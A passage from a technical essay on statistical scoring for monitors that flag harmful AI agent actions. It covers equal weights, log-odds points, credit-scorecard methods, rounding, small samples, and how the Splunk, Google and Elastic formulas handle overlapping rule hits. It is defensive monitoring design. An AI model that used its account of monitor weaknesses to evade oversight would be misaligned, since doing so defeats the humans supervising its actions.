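| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The Illinois grades have two figures because two groups of students tried to predict them. Equal weights beat the average judge every time. Even random weights did, as long as each had the right sign. The judges' 0.19 at Oregon rests on only 23 students, so it is weak evidence, but the psychiatric result is firmer. There, only 5 of 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and none did better than regression.

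Equal weights and regression were closer in performance, and which did better seems to have depended on the amount of data. Regression did clearly better on the psychiatric patients, with 78 cases per predictor, and slightly worse on the Illinois grades, with 9. At Oregon, it did worse after its weights were fitted to half of the students, or about 18 per predictor. These results roughly fit Dawes's rule of thumb that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights.

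Equal weights do so well because changing the weights has little effect on the totals. For example, if two predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and one person weights them 1 and 2 while another weights them 2 and 1, their totals still have a correlation of 0.80. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that, under very general conditions, replacing regression weights with equal ones loses almost no accuracy on the original data.

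In Dawes's account, experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. This is encouraging for monitors that add up points from rules written by security engineers.

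Statisticians have disagreed about how widely the argument for equal weights applies. Pruzek and Frederick replied to Wainer in 1978 that equal weights are beneficial only in very limited situations. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, ran large prediction contests and strongly favored simple weights. Nelson repeated part of their work in a thesis, but restricted the simulations to conditions plausible in social science, got quite different results and concluded that researchers should not abandon regression. The case for simple methods is strongest when there are few examples. Simsek, in *Learning from Small Samples*, found on 63 data sets that simple rules, including equal-weight counts, make substantial progress after only a few examples.

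### Do Dawes's conditions hold for agents?

Equal weights require that a higher value of each predictor means a higher risk, whatever the other values are. Warning rules mostly meet this condition because people write them to detect harm. But a rule that fires on hacking tools may raise suspicion by itself and lower it when another rule has found malware in the same folder, since the agent may be running a security test.

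Data is usually scarce at the start. When harm is rare, applying Dawes's rule of thumb to the harmful cases alone is safer. A monitor with 40 rules would then need 600 to 800 harmful cases. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a company would have to find every harmful action among 600,000 to 800,000 actions to collect that many. With only two rules, 30 to 40 harmful cases might be enough. A large company could have enough cases to stop using equal weights fairly quickly, while a small one with many rules might never have enough.

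Dawes also recommends equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome. In the 1970s, Denver's officials could not agree on which bullets the police should use or how to weigh stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman gave the three equal weight and combined them with ballistics experts' ratings. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. The weights may not have mattered much, because only eight bullets were worth considering under any weighting. In agent monitoring, by contrast, people can measure the outcome, though slowly and with mistakes. The resulting labels are noisy, which favours simple weights.

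Dawes's equal weights also apply only to standardised predictors, each divided by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Standardising matters even for rules, whose values are always 0 or 1, because a rule that rarely fires has a small spread, so each of its hits counts for more. A hit on a rule that fires on one action in 10,000 would count about 17 times as much as a hit on rule A, which fires on about 3% of actions. Dawes therefore did not test giving every rule one point, or giving it 5, 4, 3 or 2 points for severity.

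The comparison with human judges doesn't fully apply either, because Dawes's claim is about judges and formulas that use the same coded information. A language model that reads the whole command has more information than a list of rule hits provides, so it might do better than a sum even though the clinicians did not.

Critics told Dawes that correlations don't reflect how much worse some mistakes are than others. Dawes answered that most social decisions are comparative. For example, a university with a fixed number of places only needs to rank its applicants. Similarly, a team that can review 100 agent actions a day only needs to rank the actions. But a monitor that blocks actions needs more than a ranking, because it must decide about each action as it arrives, and the highest-scoring action on a quiet day may still be harmless.

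## Deriving points from data

Once a team has a set of labelled cases, it can calculate the points instead of choosing them, so that the total converts directly into a probability of harm.

### From Bayes' rule to points

Bayes' formula multiplies the odds of harm by a likelihood ratio for the whole pattern of hits. Two rules have four possible patterns, but 40 rules have about a trillion, and no team can count how often each one occurs in harmful actions. The calculation becomes manageable if hits are independent within each class. Among harmful actions, rule B would then fire equally often whether or not rule A has fired, and the same would hold among harmless actions. The rules may still tend to fire together overall, because both fire more often when an action is harmful.

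Under this assumption, the probability of a pattern in each class is the product of the probabilities for the individual rules. The likelihood ratio of the pattern is then a product too:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio for rule 1 × ratio for rule 2 × …

Taking logarithms gives a sum:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before + log ratio for rule 1 + log ratio for rule 2 + …

Each log ratio depends on only one rule, so it can serve as that rule's points. Multiplying every term by the same constant changes only the units. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good uses the title phrase for the log ratio, and lenders use it too.

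Codebreakers added up evidence this way in the Second World War. *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), written during the war, explains the method with made-up figures about a man who died in bed. One man in five dies of heart failure. Two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men, so dying in bed has a likelihood ratio of 8/3. Turing measures evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so dying in bed adds 4.3 decibans. A father who died of heart failure adds 3.8 and a ground-floor bedroom adds 10, for a total of 18.1. The prior odds of 1 to 4 subtract 6, which leaves 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 that the man died of heart failure.

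For the running example, let 10 points double the odds of harm. Each likelihood ratio is then worth 10 times its base-2 logarithm:

| | Odds or likelihood ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 to 999 | −100 |
| Rule A fires | 20 | +43 |
| Rule A stays silent | 0.41 | −13 |
| Rule B fires | 25 | +46 |
| Rule B stays silent | 0.51 | −10 |

A total of 0 means even odds. An action that sets off only rule A totals −67, which correctly gives a probability of about 1%. An action that sets off both rules totals −11, which gives 32%. The true figure is 2.9%, and the score overestimates it because the two rules are far from independent.

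If every rule always runs, the team can simplify the table by starting every action at −123 and adding 56 points for each hit. Otherwise, it should give −13 or −10 only to a rule that runs without a hit, and 0 to a rule that could not run. A score of 0 is correct only if rules fail to run as often on harmful actions as on harmless ones. If attackers encrypt files so that the scanner can't read them, a rule's failure to run is evidence of harm and should have its own points.

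### How lenders build a scorecard

A credit scorecard is a lookup table that converts facts about a borrower into points, as MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards* explains. A textbook chapter, *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, builds a small one from 4,000 simulated borrowers, of whom 818 default. The scorecard uses only each borrower's type of employment and debt as a share of income.

The first step is binning, which divides each measurement into ranges. For debt, the chapter uses five:

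| Debt / income | Repaid | Defaulted | Default rate | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.10 | 427 | 35 | 7.6% | 1.14 | 298 |
| 0.10–0.25 | 1,068 | 126 | 10.6% | 0.78 | 287 |
| 0.25–0.40 | 832 | 166 | 16.6% | 0.25 | 271 |
| 0.40–0.60 | 545 | 203 | 27.1% | −0.37 | 252 |
| 0.60 or more | 310 | 288 | 48.2% | −1.28 | 224 |

The default rate should rise steadily from bin to bin. If one bin broke the pattern, the developer would merge it with a neighbour.

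The second step gives each bin a weight of evidence. The lowest bin contains 13.4% of the borrowers who repaid and 4.3% of those who defaulted. The ratio of these shares is 3.1, and its natural logarithm, 1.14, is the bin's weight. Lenders put the share of good cases in the numerator, so a positive weight means a safer borrower, whereas positive points for the agent actions above mean a riskier action.

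In the third step, logistic regression fits a weight for each fact:

log-odds of default = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (evidence from debt) + *b*₂ × (evidence from employment)

Logistic regression fits the values of *b* that make the outcomes in the data most probable. These are −1.36 for *b*₀, −1.06 for *b*₁ and −1.16 for *b*₂. If the two facts were independent within each class, *b*₁ and *b*₂ would be −1 and the lender could add up the weights of evidence. Both are close to −1 because the simulation generated debt and employment separately. The constant *b*₀ is almost exactly the log of the base odds of default, 818 to 3,182.

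The last step converts log-odds into a convenient scale. The lender chooses a score for some reference odds and a number of "points to double the odds":

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

factor = points to double the odds / ln 2

offset = reference score − factor × ln(reference odds)

The documentation for Toad, a scorecard software package, takes the standard example from a textbook. In this example, a score of 600 means odds of 50 to 1, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds, so a score of 620 means odds of 100 to 1. The factor is 20 / ln 2 = 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.12.

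To get the points for each bin, the developer multiplies its weight of evidence by −factor × *b* and adds an equal share of the constant part, offset − factor × *b*₀. In the textbook example, a borrower whose debt is 0.32 of income gets 271.0 points, and being self-employed adds 260.9. The total of 531.9 corresponds to odds of 4.7 to 1 against default, or a 17.5% chance of default. A lender can set its cut-off in either points or probability.

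A warning rule needs little binning because it already divides actions into those that trigger it and those that don't. Binning helps with measurements, such as the number of megabytes an action sends. Instead of one rule that triggers above 10 megabytes, a team could use five ranges and derive the points for each from data.

Lenders also check for predictors that seem too accurate. They compute an "information value" by multiplying each bin's weight of evidence by the difference between the share of all good cases and the share of all bad cases that fall in that bin, then adding up the results. If the total is above 0.5, they suspect that the predictor contains the outcome. Rule A has an information value of 2.2, so a monitor would need a different threshold, but a rule will still look better than it is if an engineer wrote it after reading the incidents that now serve as labels.

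### What logistic regression does about overlap

McDonald, Smith and colleagues show in *Non-Linearity of Scorecard Log-Odds* that logistic regression on a single binned variable reproduces the weights of evidence. When several variables overlap, it spreads the weight among them. In the running example of a million actions, the fitted regression starts every action at −113 points and adds 42 for a hit on rule A and 22 for a hit on rule B. Taking each rule alone gives −123, 56 and 56. Rule B loses the most points because it rarely fires without A, so it adds little once A has fired. An action that hits both rules now totals −49 points, or a probability of 3.2%, close to the true 2.9%.

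The result is still a sum, so the improvement makes the estimate worse for actions that set off only B. They now get a probability of 0.18%, when the true figure is 1.0%. The regression leaves this error because B fires alone on only 5,045 actions, while both rules fire on 15,435. Removing the error requires a separate weight for when both rules fire.

A rule's fitted points also depend on which other rules are in the model. If the team retired rule A and left B at 22 points, the monitor would underrate B's hits, which should now score 56. Whenever the team adds or removes a rule, it has to refit the others.

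McDonald and colleagues, who worked at Lloyds Banking Group, explain that overlap can even give a predictor a weight with the wrong sign, to offset an excessive weight elsewhere. They think the most important cause of overlap is missing data, since a borrower whom the credit bureau can't match has gaps in many variables at once. A monitor would have the same problem if several rules relied on the same log and that log became unavailable.

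Dropping overlapping predictors makes the weights easier to interpret, but it can make the score much less predictive. McDonald and colleagues kept only the stronger predictor from each overlapping pair in one of the bank's scorecards. By the time they had removed every correlation above 0.1, the scorecard's Gini coefficient (twice the AUROC, minus 1) had fallen by about half.

### Rounding to whole points

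At 10 points per doubling, rounding a rule's points to the nearest whole number changes the odds by at most 3.5%. The wartime codebreakers used a coarser scale. Good recalls that they first recorded evidence to a tenth of a deciban, then switched at his suggestion to whole half-decibans, each of which changes the odds by 12%. This saved a lot of writing and eyestrain with little loss of accuracy.

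Rounding does more damage when the points must be small enough to add mentally. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) compared ways of producing scores with at most five predictors, each worth between −5 and 5 points. One task was to predict which of 32,561 people in US census data earned over $50,000. They measured calibration error as the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency, on data not used for fitting.

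| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Round each weight | 0.787 | 10.5% |
| Scale the largest weight to 5, then round | 0.813 | 19.5% |
| Give every predictor 1 point, plus or minus | 0.814 | 25.4% |
| RiskSLIM | 0.854 | 2.6% |

Plain rounding removes any predictor whose weight is below 0.5. On another task, predicting which customers would open a bank account after a marketing call, it removed every predictor from the final model. Plain rounding had an average AUROC of 0.574 on held-out data, compared with 0.760 for RiskSLIM.

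Scaling the weights up before rounding keeps the small ones from becoming zero, but it also stretches the log-odds, so the probabilities become too extreme. A credit scorecard avoids this by recording the scaling factor and dividing by it when converting points back into odds. Much of the 19.5% error may therefore come from leaving out that step. Ustun and Rudin found that adjusting the probabilities afterwards improved calibration but could not fix a poor ranking.

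RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's own method, searches directly for the whole-number points that best fit the data. It measures fit the same way logistic regression does and adds a small penalty for each predictor used. It also reports how far its answer could be from the best possible one. On the smallest data set, 961 breast cancer cases, it ranked no better than scaling and rounding (0.843 against 0.846), but its calibration error was 5.0%, compared with 16.2% for scaling and rounding.

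*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a quicker method, which fits ordinary decimal weights for a few predictors and multiplies them by each of about 20 constants. It then rounds the weights one at a time, choosing the rounding that harms the fit least at each step. Like a credit scorecard, it keeps the constant so that it can convert the points back into probabilities. On loan data with heavily overlapping predictors, RiskSLIM reached a 15-minute time limit for every score with more than one predictor. FasterRisk finishes within minutes, and it ranked the loan cases better. It also returns many scores that fit almost equally well, so engineers could pick the one that makes most sense to them.

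Rudin worked on both methods. The rarest outcome in Ustun and Rudin's six comparisons occurred in 11% of cases, so the results may not carry over to a monitor whose base rate is 0.1%. A monitor also may not need small whole numbers. In *Class(ic) Scorecards*, Scallan (2011) traces bins and two-digit points to the 1960s, when people calculated scores by hand, and considers that reason for using them out of date. A monitor can add decimals internally and show reviewers rounded points.

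### Fitting with few harmful cases

For most monitors, a shortage of harmful cases will distort the points more than rounding does. Scallan gives a formula for the variance of a weight of evidence, which for a warning rule is:

variance = 1/harmful hits + 1/harmless hits − 1/all harmful actions − 1/all harmless actions

Suppose another rule fires in 10% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, so a hit should score 33 points. In 20,000 actions, a team would expect 20 harmful ones, with the rule firing on two of them and on 200 harmless actions. The variance is 0.455, and nearly all of it comes from having only two harmful hits. The estimate could plausibly be from 14 to 52 points. After a million actions, 1,000 of them harmful, the range would narrow to between 31 and 36.

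Collecting more harmless actions would hardly help. A team can save effort by keeping every harmful action and a random 1% of the harmless ones. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion for binary logistic regression analysis* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) notes that sampling the two classes at different rates affects only the constant in a logistic model. Harm would look 100 times more common than it is, so the team would subtract 66 points from the starting value.

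With 20 harmful cases, there is also a 12% chance that the rule fires on none of them. Its estimated likelihood ratio is then 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Conversely, a rule that has fired only twice, both times on harmful actions, would get infinitely many points. Statisticians call this separation, and it leaves logistic regression with no finite best weight.

Van Smeden and colleagues studied small samples in 465 simulated scenarios, with 10,000 data sets for each. With 6 to 10 cases of the rarer outcome per fitted weight, the weights were on average 8.4% too far from zero, which makes probabilities too extreme. With 20 to 30 cases per weight, this bias fell to 2.9%. Random error was a larger problem than bias, and at 6 to 10 cases the typical error was about 0.41 on a true weight of 0.69.

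Van Smeden and colleagues found little support for the popular rule that ten cases per weight are enough. One earlier study had supported it, another had found serious problems mainly at two to four cases, and a third had found problems even above ten. The studies disagreed partly because they treated data sets with separation differently. A team shouldn't treat any such number as a guarantee, and it should count every fitted weight, including those for extra bins and pairs of rules.

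The problem is worse when there are many candidate rules and software chooses the ones that look predictive. Scallan tried this with 100 predictors made of random numbers, 1,000 good cases and between 100 and 1,000 bad ones. Every model the software built passed a significance test at the 0.1% level, although none of the predictors had any predictive value.

One remedy is to add a penalty on large weights, so that a weight moves far from zero only if enough cases support it. Firth's correction is a light penalty that keeps every weight finite. In van Smeden and colleagues' simulations with 6 to 10 cases per weight, it cut the average overstatement from 8.4% to 0.4%. But the typical error fell only from 0.41 to 0.35, because there were still too few cases.

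For a single rule, Firth's correction is equivalent to adding half a case to each count. The rule that fired twice, both times on harmful actions, then has 2.5 harmful hits and 0.5 harmless ones, which puts the odds that its next hit is harmful at 5 to 1. Two cases are weak evidence for odds that high. A stronger penalty would pull the rule's weight closer to zero, but that means assuming the rule is probably useless, and the engineer who wrote it may have good reasons to think otherwise.

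To set an expert prior, an engineer estimates the points before seeing the data and states how uncertain the estimate is. The data then adjust the estimate. Good argues that, at least in legal cases, people should find it easier to judge a likelihood ratio directly than to judge the two tiny probabilities it compares. An engineer could likewise estimate how many times more often a rule fires on harmful actions than on harmless ones.

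Suppose the engineer assigns 20 points, with a standard error of 10, to the rule that should have 33. If the estimate from 20 harmful cases is 33 points, also with a standard error of about 10, weighting the two by their precision gives 27. With 1,000 harmful cases, the data's standard error falls to 1.4 and the combined estimate is 33, so the engineer's mistake has little effect. A team that began with hand-set points can use them as priors in this way after converting them to the log-odds scale.

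Experts can also fix only the direction of each weight. Ustun and Rudin did this with Massachusetts General Hospital for a score that predicts seizures from brain recordings. They used 5,427 recordings and did not allow known risk factors, such as earlier seizures, to lower the predicted risk. The resulting score has six items worth 1 or 2 points each. A total of 0 means a risk below 5%, 3 means 50%, and 6 or more means over 95%. Its AUROC on held-out data was 0.819, and its calibration error was 2.7%. A monitor's designers could similarly forbid negative points for hits on rules that detect harm, except where a hit can be reassuring, such as when hacking tools appear in a security test.

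## When several rules fire on the same event

Adding up points set separately for each rule overstates the risk when rules overlap. Logistic regression can correct much of this, but it needs examples of harmful actions, which a new team may not have. The team can still measure part of the overlap, and security products offer several ways to discount it within a point score.

### The double-counting arithmetic

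In the running example, rule A flags a credential file read and rule B flags a secret in outgoing data. If we assume the rules fire independently within each class, an event that triggers both gets a likelihood ratio of 20 × 25 = 500, but the true ratio is 30. With prior odds of 1 to 999, this error raises the estimated probability of harm from 2.9% to 33%.

The counts per million actions show where the error comes from:

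| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A fires | 600 | 29,970 |
| B fires | 500 | 19,980 |
| Both fire, if independent | 300 | 599 |
| Both fire, in fact | 450 | 14,985 |
| Actual count ÷ independent count | 1.5 | 25 |

Under the independence assumption, 899 events would trigger both rules, and 300 of them (33%) would be harmful. In fact, 15,435 events trigger both, and 450 of them (2.9%) are harmful. A team that trusted the 33% figure would expect about 5,150 of the 15,435 to be harmful.

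The two rules fire together 1.5 times as often on harmful actions as independence predicts, and 25 times as often on harmless ones. Correcting for this reduces the ratio from 500 to 500 × 1.5 / 25 = 30. If the two factors were equal, the ratio of 500 would be correct, however often the rules fired together.

Of the actions that set off A, B fires on 75% of the harmful ones and 50% of the harmless ones. Once A has fired, a hit on B therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 25.

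The error grows with every overlapping rule. Suppose an engineer adds an exact copy of rule A under another name. The copy adds no information about any action, but the product for an action that sets off all three rules is now 20 × 20 × 25 = 10,000, and the estimated probability is 91%.

### Probabilities can double count too

Multiplying separate likelihood ratios in this way is called naive Bayes. Bayes' formula gives an output between 0 and 1, but for the double hit that output is wrong by a factor of more than 11. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) warns that naive Bayes can be overconfident, especially when signals are not independent, and adds a step to recalibrate the probabilities.

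*The Mysterious Optimality of Naive Bayes* defends naive Bayes with three examples in which it gave excellent results even though the inputs were correlated. The paper also proves that, if nothing is known about the correlations and all of them are equally likely, naive Bayes has the smallest average error.

Neither result is very reassuring for monitoring. Security rules are more likely to overlap than to exclude each other, because engineers often write several rules for one kind of attack, and a team can learn much about the overlap by counting how often rules fire together. Good recognition also doesn't require good probabilities. In the running example, naive Bayes correctly ranks double hits above single hits, so a team that only needs a ranking might never notice that the probabilities are inaccurate.

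With more rules, double counting can also distort the ranking. Suppose a third rule, C, fires on 10% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones, independently of A and B within each class. An action that sets off only C has a 3.5% chance of being harmful, while one that sets off A and B but not C has a 2.6% chance. Naive Bayes gives them 2.1% and 31%, so it ranks them in the wrong order, and a later correction that preserves the order of the scores can't fix that.

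Noisy-OR is another common way to combine probabilities:

combined probability = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)…

The chance that at least one of several independent causes produces harm is one minus the product of the chances that each does not. *The Risk Math*, an online lesson on scoring crypto tokens, uses this formula to combine four risk scores between 0 and 1. Four scores of 0.3 would give 0.76, but if all four reflected the same fact, the result should be 0.3.

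Considering each rule on its own, an action that sets off rule A has a 2.0% chance of being harmful, and one that sets off rule B has a 2.4% chance. For an action that sets off both, noisy-OR combines these into 4.4%, about one and a half times the true 2.9%. This error is much smaller than that of naive Bayes, but duplicate rules still inflate the estimate. Ten copies of rule A would raise the estimate for a credential read from 2.0% to 18%.

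Noisy-OR can also give a probability that is far too low. If the hits on A and B were independent within each class, the true probability would be 33%, but noisy-OR would still give 4.4%. The formula works better when hits point to separate dangers, such as a data leak and a deleted backup, than when they are several clues about the same danger.

### Finding the overlap

The open-source spam filter SpamAssassin also adds up points for rules. Apache SpamAssassin's *Using 'overlap'* describes its tool for counting the messages that hit both rules in a pair. The tool also gives the share of each rule's hits that the other rule hit too. In one example, two rules about drug advertisements hit the same 87 messages, which were all of the first rule's hits and 69% of the second's.

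The measured overlap depends on which messages are counted. The log in that example contained only spam, which corresponds to counting only harmful actions. A team that did this in the running example would find that A also fires on 90% of the harmful actions that trigger B, and might conclude that B is nearly useless. It would miss the more damaging overlap, which is among harmless actions. SpamAssassin's *hit-frequencies* program takes separate logs of spam and legitimate mail and has an option to measure overlap.

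It is easy to measure how often two rules fire together on harmless actions, because almost all traffic is harmless. In 20,000 actions, a team would expect both rules to fire on about 300 harmless ones, compared with 12 if the rules were independent, and would hardly need labels to see the difference. The same traffic would contain about 20 harmful actions. The team would expect both rules to fire on nine of them, compared with six if the rules were independent, and a difference of three could easily be chance.

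The harmless count alone puts an upper limit on the probability. Both rules can fire in at most 100% of harmful actions, so the ratio for a double hit is at most 100/1.5, or 67, and the probability is at most 6.3%. If the team also knows that B fires in only half of harmful actions, the ratio is at most 50/1.5, or 33, and the probability is at most 3.2%. So a team with a reasonable idea of the base rate can rule out the 33% estimate before it has seen a harmful double hit.

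Both rules fire more often on harmful actions, so across all traffic they would fire together more often than their overall hit rates predict, even if they were independent within each class. They would fire together on 899 actions per million, compared with the 626 predicted from the overall rates. A small excess in unlabelled traffic is therefore weak evidence of double counting, but an excess of 25 times is strong evidence.

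The rules' code is worth reading too, since it can reveal overlaps that are still too rare to count. Apache SpamAssassin's *Hit Frequencies* recommends measuring overlap when two rules may be checking the same data or hitting exactly the same messages. For an agent monitor, there are three things to look for:

- **A shared trigger.** Two rules may match the same text, such as the name of a key file, so that one file name sets off both.
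- **A shared parser.** If the code that splits up shell commands mistakes a quoted example for a real command, every rule that relies on that code can fire at once.
- **A shared data source.** Two rules may consult the same list of suspicious addresses, and one wrong entry then causes two false alarms.

An engineer who suspects that two rules fired on the same text can remove that text from a logged action and run the rules again. If neither rule fires, the text triggered both.

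Someone reading the code might not have noticed the overlap between A and B, because one checks which files an action reads and the other checks what it sends. They could fire together on harmless actions because many ordinary jobs log in to a service by reading a key and sending it. In that case the overlap comes from the work that agents do, and you could find it only from the counts.

### Duplicates and corroboration

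Two rules that often fire together may still provide more evidence than one. The value of the second hit depends on how much it raises the odds after the first. A copy of rule A has a likelihood ratio of 1 once A has fired, so it adds nothing. Rule B has a ratio of 1.5 after A, which is weak corroboration. If B were independent of A within each class, it would keep its full ratio of 25.

Two rules firing together can even be stronger evidence of harm than independence predicts. Suppose A and B still fired together in 45% of harmful actions but in only 0.03% of harmless ones, half the rate independence predicts. The ratio for the pair would be 1,500, three times the product of the separate ratios. A team that merged the two rules because they often fired together in real attacks would lose its strongest evidence.

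Two rules corroborate each other most strongly when their false alarms have different causes. Suppose one rule fires because a command contains the name of a key file, and another fires because the receiving address has never appeared in the company's traffic. A test file with the same name as the key file might set off the first rule, but it wouldn't make the second more likely to fire.

An overlap of 100% can also be deliberate. In SpamAssassin's example, every message that hit the rule T_DRUGS_SLEEP_EREC also hit the separate rules for sleep drugs and erectile drugs, so the first rule seems to detect the combination. The points for such a rule can correct the total for the pair, even though the rule is not separate evidence. For example, a monitor could give negative points to a rule that fires only when both A and B do. This works well for one pair, but 40 rules have 780 pairs, and modelling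 how all the hits occur together is a larger task.

### Counting a group once

The simpler repairs apply one formula to all the hits. The comparison here uses the points derived earlier for each rule alone. The score starts at −123, each hit adds 56 points, and every 10 points doubles the odds. When two rules fire, these points total −11, but the total should be −51, so the second hit should add only 16 points.

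The products below mostly score a user or a machine over several days, and none uses log-odds points. Applying their formulas to the running example therefore tests the formulas but doesn't measure the products' accuracy.

Splunk, whose software collects and searches security logs, advises customers to remove duplicate alerts before adding up the points, so that each event counts only once. *Removing redundant alerts with the dedup command* describes how to do this in version 7 of Splunk's security product. The administrator lists noisy rules and message types, and a search gives all their alerts the same label. Every other alert keeps its own message as its label. The search then deletes alerts that match an earlier one and adds up the points for the rest.

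Splunk's sample search deletes an alert only if both its label and its score match those of an earlier alert. Two alerts with the same label would therefore both count if one scored 3 points and the other 5. The sample also puts intrusion alerts and data-loss alerts under a single label, so it would merge an intrusion alert with an unrelated data-loss alert that had the same score. Splunk describes the procedure as illustrative, and anyone who copies it should define the groups of duplicate alerts more carefully.

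If rules A and B form a group that counts only once, an event that triggers both scores 56 points, the same as an event that triggers one. The estimated probability is 1.0%, about a third of the true probability. If the hits were independent, the estimate would still be 1.0%, but the true probability would be 33%. Counting a group once is right when its rules are exact copies, but otherwise it ignores all the extra evidence from additional hits.

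Another method is to discount a rule wherever it fires. A search in Splunk's *Essential RBA searches* counts how many different rules have fired and lets the administrator reduce how much a noisy rule adds to the count. Subtracting 0.75 makes the rule count as a quarter of a rule. With that setting for rule B, an event that triggered both A and B would count as 1.25 rules. But B would also count as a quarter of a rule when it fired alone, although its lone hits are just as informative as A's.

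Splunk's newer entity risk score ranges from 0 to 100. Splunk first scales each alert's score by how rarely its rule fires and how often the rule has been right. It then takes a weighted average of five quantities: the sum of all scores, the highest score, the total number of alerts, the number of alerts that score at least 50, and the sum of each rule's highest score.

In that last sum, ten alerts from rule A don't count ten times, but A and B both still count in full because they are different rules. The adjustment for accuracy doesn't solve this, because it is calculated for each rule separately. Rule B is accurate by itself, so it would keep a high weight even though it adds little information once A has fired.

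In *Operationalizing Entity Risk Scoring in Splunk Enterprise Security 8.3+*, Splunk employee 7thdrxn explains why the company moved away from plain sums. Many of the scored events also occur in harmless activity, so a sum can keep growing and may only show that a rule needs tuning. The post says the new score provides an instant "threat probability", but it doesn't describe any comparison of the score with outcomes.

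### Discounting the lower alerts

Google's security product keeps the highest alert in full and reduces the rest. Google Cloud's *Risk Analytics overview* gives the formula:

score = highest alert + weighting × sum of the other alerts

The weighting can range from 0 to 1, and the default is 0.2. A weighting of 1 gives the plain sum, while a weighting of 0 counts only the highest alert.

With the default weighting of 0.2, a double hit in the running example scores 56 + 0.2 × 56, or 67 points. That gives an estimate of 2.0%, which is closer to the true 2.9% than the estimate from counting the group once. A weighting of 0.3 would give 3.0%. But the same weighting applies to every pair of alerts, so if the hits were independent, the default would still give 2.0% when the correct figure would be 33%.

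The discount slows the growth of the score but doesn't stop it. Ninichuck (2026), in *Adoption Guide*, gives the example of a user with one alert of 90 for stolen credentials and 25 alerts of 30. The smaller alerts add up to 750, which the discount reduces to a fifth, or 150, for a total of 240. Even after the discount, the 25 minor alerts contribute more than the serious one. Ninichuck, a Google employee, presents this as a compromise, since a noisy rule can't inflate the score right away but a user with many weak alerts will eventually cross a threshold. The user will cross it even if the 25 alerts are all copies of one false alarm.

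Google then rescales the totals to a range from 1 to 1,000, using the lowest and highest totals among all the users and machines it scores. The same alerts can receive a different score when another user's or machine's total changes. If totals run from 15 to 1,000, a total of 240 becomes about 229. If one machine then reaches 4,000, the same 240 becomes about 57. This may be fine for choosing which users or machines to investigate first, but a fixed threshold for blocking actions would correspond to a different total from day to day.

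Elastic, another maker of security software, reduces each alert according to its rank. Elastic's *Entity risk scoring* gives an example in which a user has alerts of 70, 45, 21, 21 and 21, and the combined score is 36.16. The documentation says that higher alerts contribute more, without giving a formula, but the following calculation reproduces the figure:

| Rank *k* | Alert | Divided by *k*^1.5 |
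|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70.00 |
| 2 | 45 | 15.91 |
| 3 | 21 | 4.04 |
| 4 | 21 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 21 | 1.88 |
| Total | 178 | 94.45 |

Dividing 94.45 by 2.612 gives 36.16. The number 2.612 is the sum of 1/*k*^1.5 over all ranks *k* from 1 to infinity, or ζ(1.5), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. This fits *Identifying "At-Risk" Entities*, in which a developer of a similar Elastic feature for computers lists the zeta function among the methods used. The exponent of 1.5 is inferred from the example, but a different formula would be unlikely to match it by chance.

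A software bug also suggests that the weights depend on rank. Elastic's *[Entity Analytics] Move risk scoring painless to static files... again* describes a fault in which alerts sometimes arrived in the wrong order and the score fell, which was fixed by sorting them. Under the formula above, putting the five example alerts in ascending order would lower the score from 36.16 to 17.0.

Dividing by 2.612 keeps the score below 100 if no single alert exceeds 100. One alert of 100 then scores only 38, which Elastic's scale labels Low, and it takes about 60 such alerts to pass 90 and reach Critical. This scoring may suit a list of users to investigate, but a monitor that has to stop an agent's action may have only one alert to act on, so it would need much lower thresholds.

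Elastic's formula caps how much repeated weak alerts can add to the score. After the alerts of 70 and 45, further alerts of 21 would add at most 10 points in total, however many there were. Under its default weighting, Google's formula adds 4.2 points for each one, with no cap.

In the running example, the second hit counts for 1/2^1.5, or 35%, of its 56 points, so a double hit scores 76 points. This leaves out the division by 2.612, which only changes the units. The estimated probability is 3.7%, a little above the true 2.9%. If the hits were independent, the estimate would be far too low. Further hits lose even more of their points. The tenth-highest counts for about 3% of its points, whether it duplicates another hit or adds new evidence.

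Elastic's next step treats the combined score as if it were a probability. Customers can rate how critical each user or machine is. The user in the example has the highest rating, "Extreme impact", which carries a weight of 2 and raises the score from 36.16 to 53.11. This matches Bayes' formula exactly if 36.16 is a percentage, because 36.16% corresponds to odds of 0.566, and doubling them gives 1.133, or 53.11%. But 36.16 is a discounted sum of severity points, and how critical a user is mainly affects how bad an attack would be, so using the formula doesn't turn the score or the weight into evidence about how likely the attack is.

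### Capping a category

A cap lets points in a category add up normally until they reach a maximum. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) uses one in a risk score for a bank's AI agents. The points come from the tools an agent can access rather than from rule hits, but the problem is similar because many harmless tools can add up to an alarming total.

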